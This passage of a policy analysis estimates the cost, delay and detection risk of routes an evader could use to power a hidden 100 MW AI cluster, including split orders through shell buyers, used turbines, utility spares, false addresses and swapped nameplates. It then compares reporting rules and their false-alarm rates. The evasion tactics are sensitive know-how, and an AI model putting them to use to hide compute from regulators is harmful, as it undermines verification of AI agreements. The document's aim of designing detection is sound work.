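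Another way to price a delay is by what the computing would have earned. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the rent for a gigawatt at about $40 billion a year on deals of three to six months, and at a quarter to just under half of that on contracts of five years or more. At the long-contract rates, six months of the model cluster's output would be worth $500 million to nearly $1 billion, before running costs. An evader can't openly rent out a hidden cluster, but these prices show what other companies would pay for the same computing.

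Only delays that hold up the whole project count toward t. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW. The model cluster is smaller and might be quicker to build. But if it takes a year, an evader who orders a transformer on the first day of construction loses no time to a 12-month wait.

An evader can also avoid the loss in value by buying the chips only when the power is ready. C is then zero during the wait, and the evader gets better chips. If performance per watt grows 1.6 times a year, chips bought two years later would do about 2.6 times as much per watt. The project still finishes later, which could matter more than the money if the evader is racing a rival.

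Under an AI agreement, an evader may not be able to put off buying chips until its power equipment arrives. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip is tracked from the factory, inspectors need to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. An evader would then have to hide chips before that date, and they would lose value in storage until the equipment arrived. Delays caused by supplier reporting would therefore be most expensive for an evader who had stockpiled chips without first securing the power to run them.

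### The routes side by side

The next table compares the routes for the model cluster. The first two rows show the baseline of buying new equipment openly. Each entry is marked S if sourced, C if calculated and J if judged. Transformer costs exclude switchgear and installation. The number of people includes only those outside the evader's organisation, assuming about four per firm.

| Route | Equipment cost | Wait for equipment | Performance loss | Firms and people | Largest feasible scale |
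|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New transformers, bought openly | $7–9 million (C) | Over 12 months (S) | None (J) | 5–10 firms, 20–40 people (J) | 1,000 MW or more (S) |
| New turbines, bought openly | $232–290 million (C) | About 6 years (S) | None (J) | 5–10 firms, 20–40 people (J) | About 1,000 MW (S) |
| New transformers, split order | $8–14 million (J) | 12–24 months (J) | Under 1% (J) | 15–25 firms, 60–100 people (J) | 100–200 MW (J) |
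| Used turbines | $50–197 million (C) | A few months to 2 years (J) | 1–5% (C) | 10–20 firms, 40–80 people (J) | 200–300 MW (J) |
| Refurbished transformers | $1.6 million for the small ones (C); main ones unknown | 1–4 weeks for the small ones (S); main ones vary | 0–7% (C) | 5–15 firms, 20–60 people (J) | 100–200 MW (J) |
| Utility spares, for a state | $5–7 million for replacements (C) | Weeks to months (J) | None (J) | 3–5 firms, 12–20 people (J) | Several hundred MW (J) |
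| Existing site with a substation | Up to $3 million (C), plus the site | 0–12 months (J) | None (J) | 5–10 firms, 20–40 people (J) | 75 MW on average, 500 MW at most (S) |

The counts of firms and people are the least certain entries, because nobody seems to have measured them. They are based on the assumption that each route needs sellers, hauliers, installers and banks, and that a split order also needs about five shell buyers. The table has no row for private evaders getting utility spares, because their chance of doing so is too small.

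The table also leaves out the wait for a grid connection, which can be much longer than the wait for a transformer. Сизов cites an International Energy Agency estimate of about seven years to connect 100 MW in Northern Virginia. An existing site is therefore valuable mainly for its connection, and replacing its transformers would be a small expense. An evader building a new grid-connected site where connection waits are long may gain nothing by getting transformers a year early.

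Performance losses look modest. The 1–5% loss for used turbines assumes seven or eight 14.5 MW machines, each available 95% of the time. The 7% loss for refurbished transformers comes from the badly matched pair described earlier. According to Epoch AI, data centers typically draw only 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, so a small power shortage would often go unnoticed. A shortage would matter more during a large training run, when most of the chips are working at once.

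### When the hidden route is cheaper

At the middle of the price ranges given earlier, 116 MW of good used turbines would cost about $75 million less than new ones, and refurbished turbines about $110 million less. These savings are 2–3% of the cost of the cluster. The turbines could also arrive four or more years earlier than new ones.

If only turbine makers have to report, an evader can buy second-hand turbines without paying a premium, so there is no added expense to deter anyone. The evader still has to find suitable machines and may spend much of the saving on repairs, but that would be true of buying second-hand even without a reporting rule.

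The comparison is less favourable if the alternative is grid power. BNP Paribas analysts put the price of power from an on-site gas plant for Meta in Ohio at $175 per megawatt-hour, about twice what industrial customers usually pay, according to Cryptopolitan. The model cluster would use about 876,000 megawatt-hours a year at full load, which would cost $153 million at that price, compared with $73 million at the average grid price in Epoch AI's model. The $175 presumably includes the cost of building the plant, so an evader with cheap used turbines might pay less.

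An extra $80 million a year is about the same as 32 days of lost chip value. On cost alone, an evader should wait for grid power if it would arrive within a month or so, and choose the turbines if the wait would be several years.

### Would money deter anyone?

Transformer prices would have to rise about 40-fold to add 10%, or $350 million, to the cost of the cluster. New turbines would have to cost only about 2.3 times as much as they do now. Cost is therefore a much weaker deterrent for a grid-connected site than for one that generates its own power with new turbines, though used turbines weaken the deterrent for self-powered sites too.

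A private company with a fixed budget might still give up if costs rose by 10%, especially if it had already borrowed heavily. But it could instead cut the cluster from, say, 100 MW to 90 MW, which would save about $350 million and still leave room for about 90,000 H100-equivalents.

Discovery would cost the evader far more. If it means losing a $3.5 billion site, each extra percentage point of risk adds $35 million in expected cost. At the 2% risk per order assumed earlier, going from seven orders to ten raises the chance of a notice from 13% to 18%. The expected cost would rise by about $180 million if every notice led to the site's discovery, or about $50 million if one in four did. Either figure is several times the price of all the transformers, so an evader should be willing to pay much more per transformer to deal with fewer sellers.

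These figures may overstate the loss, since an authority might let a company declare the site and keep it. They may also understate the loss, because they leave out fines, prison and the value of the work in progress.

A hidden cluster also needs people to run it, whatever its source of power. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day, and many would need a technician. Epoch AI's model includes $40 million a year for staff at a 1 GW site. That scales to $4 million for a site the size of the model cluster, enough to pay about 40 people $100,000 each.

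A split order could involve more outsiders than the cluster has permanent staff. The staff may know much more about the project, but the evader can choose and pay them, which gives them a reason to stay quiet that a haulier or a clerk at a transformer factory doesn't have.

Shell buyers may attract less attention than they once did. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a shift in AI data center financing toward joint ventures, leases and special-purpose vehicles (companies set up to hold a single project). These arrangements separate the users of the computing from the owners of the equipment, so a new company buying transformers for an unnamed customer may be part of an ordinary financing deal.

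### Smaller and larger clusters

Costs rise roughly in proportion to a cluster's size, but a large cluster can require an impractical number of buyers and machines. The next table assumes that suppliers must report any transformer above 50 MVA and any buyer who takes more than 50 MVA in a year.

| | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $350 million | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
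| 100% premium on power equipment | $53 million | $525 million | $5.3 billion |
| Six-month delay | $45 million | $450 million | $4.5 billion |
| Buyers needed to avoid a report within a year | 1 | 5 | 43 |
| Used 14.5 MW turbines, with none in reserve | 1 | 7 | 69 |

At 10 MW, avoiding supplier reporting costs the evader nothing, because they don't need an evasion route. One company could openly order two 12 MVA main transformers and four small ones, 34 MVA in total, without triggering a report.

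With distributed training, ten such sites could replace the model cluster, but they would need ten buildings and ten groups of staff. If each site has an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance that an authority finds at least one is 65%. The expected loss of equipment is still 10%, the same as for one large site with a 10% chance of discovery, because each discovery exposes only a tenth of the equipment. The expected loss is higher only if the first discovery leads investigators to the other sites or reveals the whole project.

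At 1,000 MW, a private evader would struggle to use any of these routes. It would need 43 companies just to hide the transformers, and 69 used turbines would be a large purchase even in today's market. ProEnergy, which converts jet engines for power generation, has sold a little over 1,000 MW in total, according to TechSpot. The hidden cluster would also be among the biggest in the world, since the largest known AI data center draws 1,037 MW of IT power.

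A private evader would also find it hard to pay $35 billion quietly. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the combined investment of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed their operating cash flow in 2026. If companies that large need outside finance, the evader would probably need it too, and its lenders would want to know what they were funding.

A large site can go undiscovered. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and says it can miss sites below 100 MW. Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. For now, an evader with a 100 MW site could benefit from looking like one of the many sites that open-source researchers haven't catalogued.

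### When the evader is a state

Paying $3.5 billion would be easier for a government than for most companies, and a government might accept a much worse design to keep the cluster secret. Teague and colleagues conclude that a well-resourced state could train a large model underwater if it accepted heavy costs and delays. They consider this unlikely because a land site disguised as an industrial building would be much easier. Its equipment could arrive in ordinary shipments, and its workers would attract little attention.

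Some states also have sources of power that no private evader could buy. Scher and Thiergart note that naval reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A state that built such a reactor on land could supply the model cluster without ordering a gas turbine or requesting a grid connection. The reactor would be very expensive and would need its own specialists, but its makers would already be used to secrecy.

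Delay also affects a state differently. Its chips still lose value in storage, but it may care more about falling behind a rival. If its cluster starts two years late, the rival's newest chips could do 2.6 times as much per watt as the ones in its warehouse. Discovery could end the agreement or provoke the other side into building a secret cluster. The $35 million for each percentage point of exposure doesn't include either loss, so a state may put far more effort than a company into keeping outsiders away. Using its own utility's spares helps it do that.

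### Mixing routes

An evader can combine routes, for example by running half the cluster from a former cryptocurrency mine and half from used turbines. The total purchase cost is the sum of the two. The full cluster has to wait for the slower route, but part of it can start sooner. Combining routes also raises the chance of discovery. If two routes have independent 10% and 15% chances of discovery, the chance that at least one is discovered is about 24%.

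Suppose the mine can supply 50 MW at once and four used turbines arrive a year later. An evader who already has $3 billion of chips and relies only on the turbines loses $900 million because all the chips sit idle for that year. Using both the mine and the turbines lets half the chips start immediately, which cuts the loss to $450 million. It also raises the chance of discovery from 15% to 24%, which adds an expected cost of about $300 million. On these made-up numbers, using both saves the evader about $150 million, before the price of the mine.

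If the evader buys chips only as power becomes available, that $450 million saving disappears. Mixing routes then makes sense mainly when getting half the computing a year early is worth the extra risk, or when no single route can supply the whole 100 MW. The second case becomes more likely as the cluster grows. At 300 MW, an evader might find one suitable mine and a dozen used turbines more easily than a single source large enough for the whole site.

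## Which reporting rules would raise the cost, and how many innocent buyers would they flag?

Lowering the threshold does little if suppliers report each order separately. An evader can still order through more buyers, buy second-hand or take over an old site. Rules that link purchases are more useful, especially if they add up capacity by site and cover resale. But they depend on buyers giving true names and addresses, and they flag many honest buyers.

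### Adding up orders by owner

Aggregating orders by beneficial owner would count all the model cluster's shell buyers as one customer. This rule would not help with used equipment, spares or old sites unless someone reported those too.

American chip controls already depend on who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Under that rule, the exporter only has to establish where one customer's parent is headquartered. Aggregating transformer orders is harder, because somebody has to discover that customers of different sellers share an owner.

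Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggest that companies that rent out AI computing share information to catch a customer who splits a project among them, but warn that antitrust law may restrict this. Transformer makers trying to catch split orders could probably avoid most of that difficulty by reporting to the government instead of to each other.

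Ownership records are the weak point. The American definition that Egan and Heim use covers anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. The 25% test alone would miss all the owners of a company split equally among five people, and control is harder to check. The United States began building a register of beneficial owners in January 2024, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

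Ownership rules can also be hard to keep in force. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates. BIS suspended the rule two months later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027.

An evader would probably respond by buying through a company it doesn't own, such as a power developer under contract. An investment fund with stakes in ten solar developers could exceed the limit without building any data centers.

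### Adding up capacity by site

Adding up orders by delivery site would catch a purchase split among several sellers or shell buyers, even if nobody knew who owned those companies. A rule of this kind for chips took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit, and together they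 draw less than 1 MW.

The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers" that share resources and balance their work as a unified whole. A similar rule for power equipment would count ten 10 MW sites as 100 MW if they worked on the same training run. But a transformer seller can't see a network link, so the operator would have to declare it.

The chip rule also covers later changes in use, even if the current holder took no part in the original sale. A rule for power equipment could do the same for a transformer that leaves its declared address, or a cryptocurrency mine that becomes an AI cluster. The chip rule gives data centers that already served the restricted customers 90 days to get a licence. Owners of existing large substations could have a similar period to declare them, which would create the starting list needed to spot conversions.

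An evader might respond by giving a false address or dividing one campus into several. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's general guidance to exporters, addresses this kind of division for chip factories. If a bridge or tunnel joins two buildings, the exporter must treat them as one facility unless BIS advises otherwise. For data centers, a shared substation would be a good equivalent to the bridge or tunnel.

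Companies may also lawfully rearrange their sites to stay under the limit. On the day the chip rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might count them together, and whether to separate the computing they provide to the restricted customers.

### Choosing a time window

A rule issued in January 2025 allowed limited chip exports without a licence and required recipients to notify BIS when they reached their maximum for the calendar year, according to JD Supra. It also required notice before any single shipment of 3.2 million units of processing performance or more, about 200 H100s. BIS has since rescinded most of that rule, but combining an annual total with a per-shipment threshold would suit transformers too.

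A rolling window is harder to get around than a calendar year, but its length matters. If the window were three years, an evader's existing chips would lose most of their value while it waited to place a second order, so it would almost certainly use more buyers instead.

Longer windows also flag more growing businesses. A factory that buys 20 MVA of transformers a year would reach 60 MVA in a three-year window but only 40 MVA in a two-year one. Two years therefore looks like a reasonable compromise.

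### Brokers and repair shops

Extending the reporting duty to brokers, repair shops, converters and leasing companies would cover most of the secondary market. BIS suggests that chip sellers ask whether a customer plans to use, stock or resell the goods, and get the name and address of any next customer. A transformer dealer often buys a unit before it has a customer for it, so the dealer would have to file its own report when it resold the unit.

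An evader could still buy a machine directly from a factory that was closing down, or buy the company that owned the machine. Requiring anyone who transfers a large machine to report the transfer would cover the first case, but the second would need a separate rule on changes of company ownership. Sales by foreign brokers would also go unreported unless the importer had to report them.

Getting small firms to comply may take some enforcement. American banks largely ignored their cash-reporting duties until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, as Egan and Heim recount. Reporting and evasion by customers both rose sharply afterward.

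Filing the reports could take little time. BIS estimates that a submission through its export licensing system takes about 30 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 equipment reports a year would take 5,000 hours, the work of two or three full-time employees across the industry. Reporting each of the 1.5 million distribution transformers shipped in the United States in 2021 would have taken more than 740,000 hours.

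### Serial numbers and transfer notices

A serial-number register would list each large machine, its owner and its location. The owner would have to send a notice whenever it sold, leased, moved or scrapped the machine. The register would cover used equipment and spares, and it would also cover equipment at old sites if it included machines already in service.

The idea is better developed for chips. Scher and Thiergart propose that companies document every transfer along the chip supply chain and that inspectors use unique identifiers to count the chips in data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier check the locations and owners of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction.

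Random checks would work less well for main transformers than for small ones, because an evader needs so few main transformers. Suppose a register lists 10,000 main transformers, two of which are secretly at the model cluster. If inspectors visit 500 at random, they have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two missing. If the register lists 100,000 small transformers and 42 of those are at the cluster, visiting 500 small transformers at random gives a 19% chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors would do better to concentrate on recent transfers and on owners with no obvious use for the equipment.

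Honest mistakes would create false leads. If 2% of the entries for the 10,000 main transformers were wrong, 200 machines would appear to be missing or in the wrong place. Converted jet engines also need a clear rule, because the engine's original serial number may not identify the finished generator set. An evader might move a nameplate from a scrapped transformer to a working one, so inspectors would need to compare the factory test report with the machine.

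### Reporting when a spare leaves storage

Utilities could report each spare they withdraw, with its serial number and destination. The authority would then hear about a diverted transformer within days instead of waiting for the utility to order a replacement.

The grid of 10,000 transformers described earlier would need about 100 spares a year for ordinary repairs. Each spare should replace a failed transformer, and an inspector could ask to see some of the failed units. This would be little work for honest utilities. But the evader most likely to get a utility's spares is a state, which could tell the utility to report a false failure or nothing at all.

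### Reports based on suspicion

Sellers could also report orders that look suspicious, whatever their size. This would catch some orders just below a threshold, as well as purchases of used equipment that a size rule would miss. BIS guidance, which lists 29 red flags for exporters, is a good working example.

Under the guidance, an exporter can normally rely on what a customer tells it. If a red flag appears, the exporter must investigate where the goods are going and how the customer will use them. It must not avoid this information, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing it. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's. If the exporter still has concerns, it should refuse the sale or send BIS the relevant information and wait.

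An exporter can refuse a suspicious order without telling anyone. The evader could then take a better explanation to another seller, so a reporting rule for power equipment should also cover refused and abandoned orders.

Many of the red flags would apply to power equipment, but honest buyers would match them too. The second and third columns are judgements about the power equipment market.

| BIS red flag | Equivalent for power equipment | Innocent buyers who would match |
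|---|---|---|
| Little or no business background | A new company orders a 60 MVA transformer | Companies set up to finance one project |
| Declines routine installation or maintenance | Refuses the maker's commissioning crew | Utilities and contractors with their own crews |
| Pays cash when financing is normal | Pays the full price in advance | Buyers competing for a scarce factory slot |
| Vague delivery dates or an out-of-the-way destination | Delivery to a storage yard | Builders whose project is late |
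| A distributor orders goods normally made for the end user | A reseller orders a matched set of main transformers | Dealers building up stock |
| Equipment doesn't suit the destination | A 50 Hz turbine goes to a 60 Hz country | Off-grid sites and exporters |

Two other groups of red flags would help with later stages of a project. One covers requests to service goods that the seller doubts the owner obtained legally, or that somebody has altered for a more advanced use. A turbine maker or repair shop could likewise report a parts request from an owner that doesn't match its records. This might reveal an unreported sale of a used turbine months later.

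The other covers new customers that seem to be replacing a restricted one, because they share its managers or want equipment designed for it. A transformer maker could look for a new company that orders the same unusual design as a customer it recently refused.

Publishing red flags also helps evaders prepare better answers. For verification in general, Baker and colleagues suggest making some details public so that outsiders can test them, and keeping others confidential. An authority could publish what sellers must look for but keep secret how it compares their reports.

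Against a private evader, the rules would cover the main routes roughly as follows:

| Rule | Split orders | Second-hand equipment | Utility spares | Existing sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up by owner | Yes, if ownership records are true | Only if resellers report | No | No |
| Add up by site | Yes, if addresses are true | Only if resellers report | Only if transfers count | Only with a starting list |
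| Rolling window | Stops spacing by one buyer | Only if resellers report | No | No |
| Brokers and repair shops report | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Serial-number register | Partly | Yes, if owners send notices | Yes | Partly |
| Spare withdrawals | No | No | Yes | No |
| Suspicion reports | Partly | Partly | Partly | Rarely, as there is little to buy |

### How many false alarms?

Suppose there are 10,000 relevant purchases a year, and an evader makes one of them. A test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent purchases would produce about 100 false alarms and at most one true one. In general, with one evader's purchase among N,

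share of alarms that are true = s ÷ (s + f × (N − 1))

where s is the chance that the test flags the evader and f is the share of innocent purchases it flags. Even with a perfect s of 100%, only about 1% of the alarms would be true. If s is 50%, the share falls to 0.5%. And if an evader appears only once in ten years, the authority will investigate about 1,000 innocent purchases for every guilty one.

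Nobody appears to have published a count of transformer or turbine purchases by size. The nearest available figures count machines or sites:

| What is counted | Number | False alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| US orders for turbines of 215 MW or more, at the pace of early 2026 | About 58 a year | Fewer than 1 |
| Data centers above 10 MW worldwide | 335–1,325 | 3–13 |
| Purchases in the worked example | 10,000 a year | 100 |
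| Data centers above 0.1 MW worldwide | 10,000–30,000 | 100–300 |
| Distribution transformers shipped in the US in 2021 | 1.5 million | 15,000 |

The data center figures come from a 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, who note that the count above 10 MW is probably too low. Most of the 1.5 million transformers were much smaller than 2.5 MVA, and one purchase can include many units. The count a regulator needs is therefore far below 1.5 million, but nobody can say how far below without sellers' records.

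If each false alarm took two days to check, one investigator could handle nearly all of 100 false alarms a year. The authority would need about 140 investigators to handle 15,000 a year.

The 1% figure is optimistic, though. New project companies are so common in data center finance that a test for new buyers might flag 20% of purchases, or 2,000 a year. Requiring three red flags would reduce this to 80 if each matched 20% of innocent purchases independently of the others. But the flags may overlap, because the same project company may be new, have no premises and be buying for an unnamed customer. If the three flags always occurred together, the total would still be 2,000.

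Other records, such as permits and grid connections, could help clear innocent buyers. If checking them cleared 95 of the 100 false alarms, only five would need a site visit. This is the best argument for combining company, customs, construction and energy records, as *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes. The check would also clear some evaders. If the first test flags 80% of evaders and the check then clears 20% of those, 64% of all evaders would still be caught.

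Adding up each site's orders before testing them would also reduce false alarms. If the 10,000 purchases were for 2,500 sites, a test that flagged 1% of sites would produce only 25 false alarms. Exempting established utilities could reduce the number further, but an evader could then use utility spares or have a utility buy equipment on its behalf.

### What a lower threshold would change

The next table shows how a lower reporting limit would affect the evader and honest buyers. It assumes that suppliers must report any transformer above the limit and any buyer whose purchases exceed it within a year. The evader stays under the limit by using smaller transformers and more shell buyers. Each shell buyer has a 3% chance of attracting attention from a bank, haulier or seller. The table also assumes that the number of innocent orders reported starts at 2,000 and rises in inverse proportion as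 the limit falls.

| Limit | Buyers needed for the model cluster | Chance that at least one attracts attention | Innocent orders reported | False alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MVA | 5 | 14% | 2,000 | 20 |
| 20 MVA | 11 | 28% | 5,000 | 50 |
| 10 MVA | 22 | 49% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2.5 MVA | 42, if the site has its own generators | 72% | 40,000 | 400 |

Lowering the reporting limit from 50 to 10 MVA multiplies the evader's chance of attracting attention by about 3.5 and the number of false alarms by five. Lowering it further, from 10 to 2.5 MVA, multiplies the chance by only about 1.5 and the false alarms by four. On these numbers, 10 MVA is a better limit than 2.5 MVA.

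The evader never exceeds the limit in this example, so every alarm the reports raise is false. The reports are still useful because they make the evader use many shell buyers. If investigators stopped following up the alarms because none had ever been true, the evader could go back to buying openly.

### The dispute over low thresholds

Supporters of low reporting thresholds argue that they force an evader to use slower routes that are easier to detect. The arithmetic supports the claim about detection if each shell buyer attracts attention independently of the others. The claim about delay is weaker because used equipment can arrive sooner than new equipment, so a low threshold would have to cover resale to slow an evader down much.

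The new chip rule shows that a government will set a low threshold when it considers the risk serious enough. But chips above the performance limit have far fewer ordinary uses than transformers, and chip sellers already had to screen their customers. The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, so there are no results yet.

Sceptics argue that ordinary industrial demand would hide purchases for AI clusters. Egan and Heim make a similar point about AI computing: a threshold low enough to cover every model would collect too much information to be useful and would burden industry. They prefer to start with the largest training runs and review the threshold regularly. The problem should be worse for transformers, because a transformer maker doesn't know what its equipment will power, while a company that rents out computing can measure how much each customer uses.

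The figures for small sites also support the sceptics. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a 100 kW computing site uses about as much power as a mid-size commercial customer, and there are millions of those. They also expect smaller sites to leave fewer traces in sales records and other documents. But at 100 MW, an authority that can add up purchases by site has far fewer innocent buyers to consider.

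Sceptics also object that a state can exempt its own suppliers. Baker and colleagues design their verification methods for cases where a government coordinates chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users against the verifier. If transformer makers joined them, lowering the threshold would only add false or incomplete reports. Only a state that had to import its equipment would still face reports from foreign sellers.

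The sceptics are therefore right about states that make their own equipment and about very small sites. A limit of around 10 MVA looks worthwhile against a private company building something like the model cluster, provided it covers resale and applies to each site's total purchases. That judgement depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the test flagged 10% of innocent orders instead of 1%, the 10 MVA limit would produce 1,000 false alarms a year, and a regulator might reasonably prefer 50 MVA.
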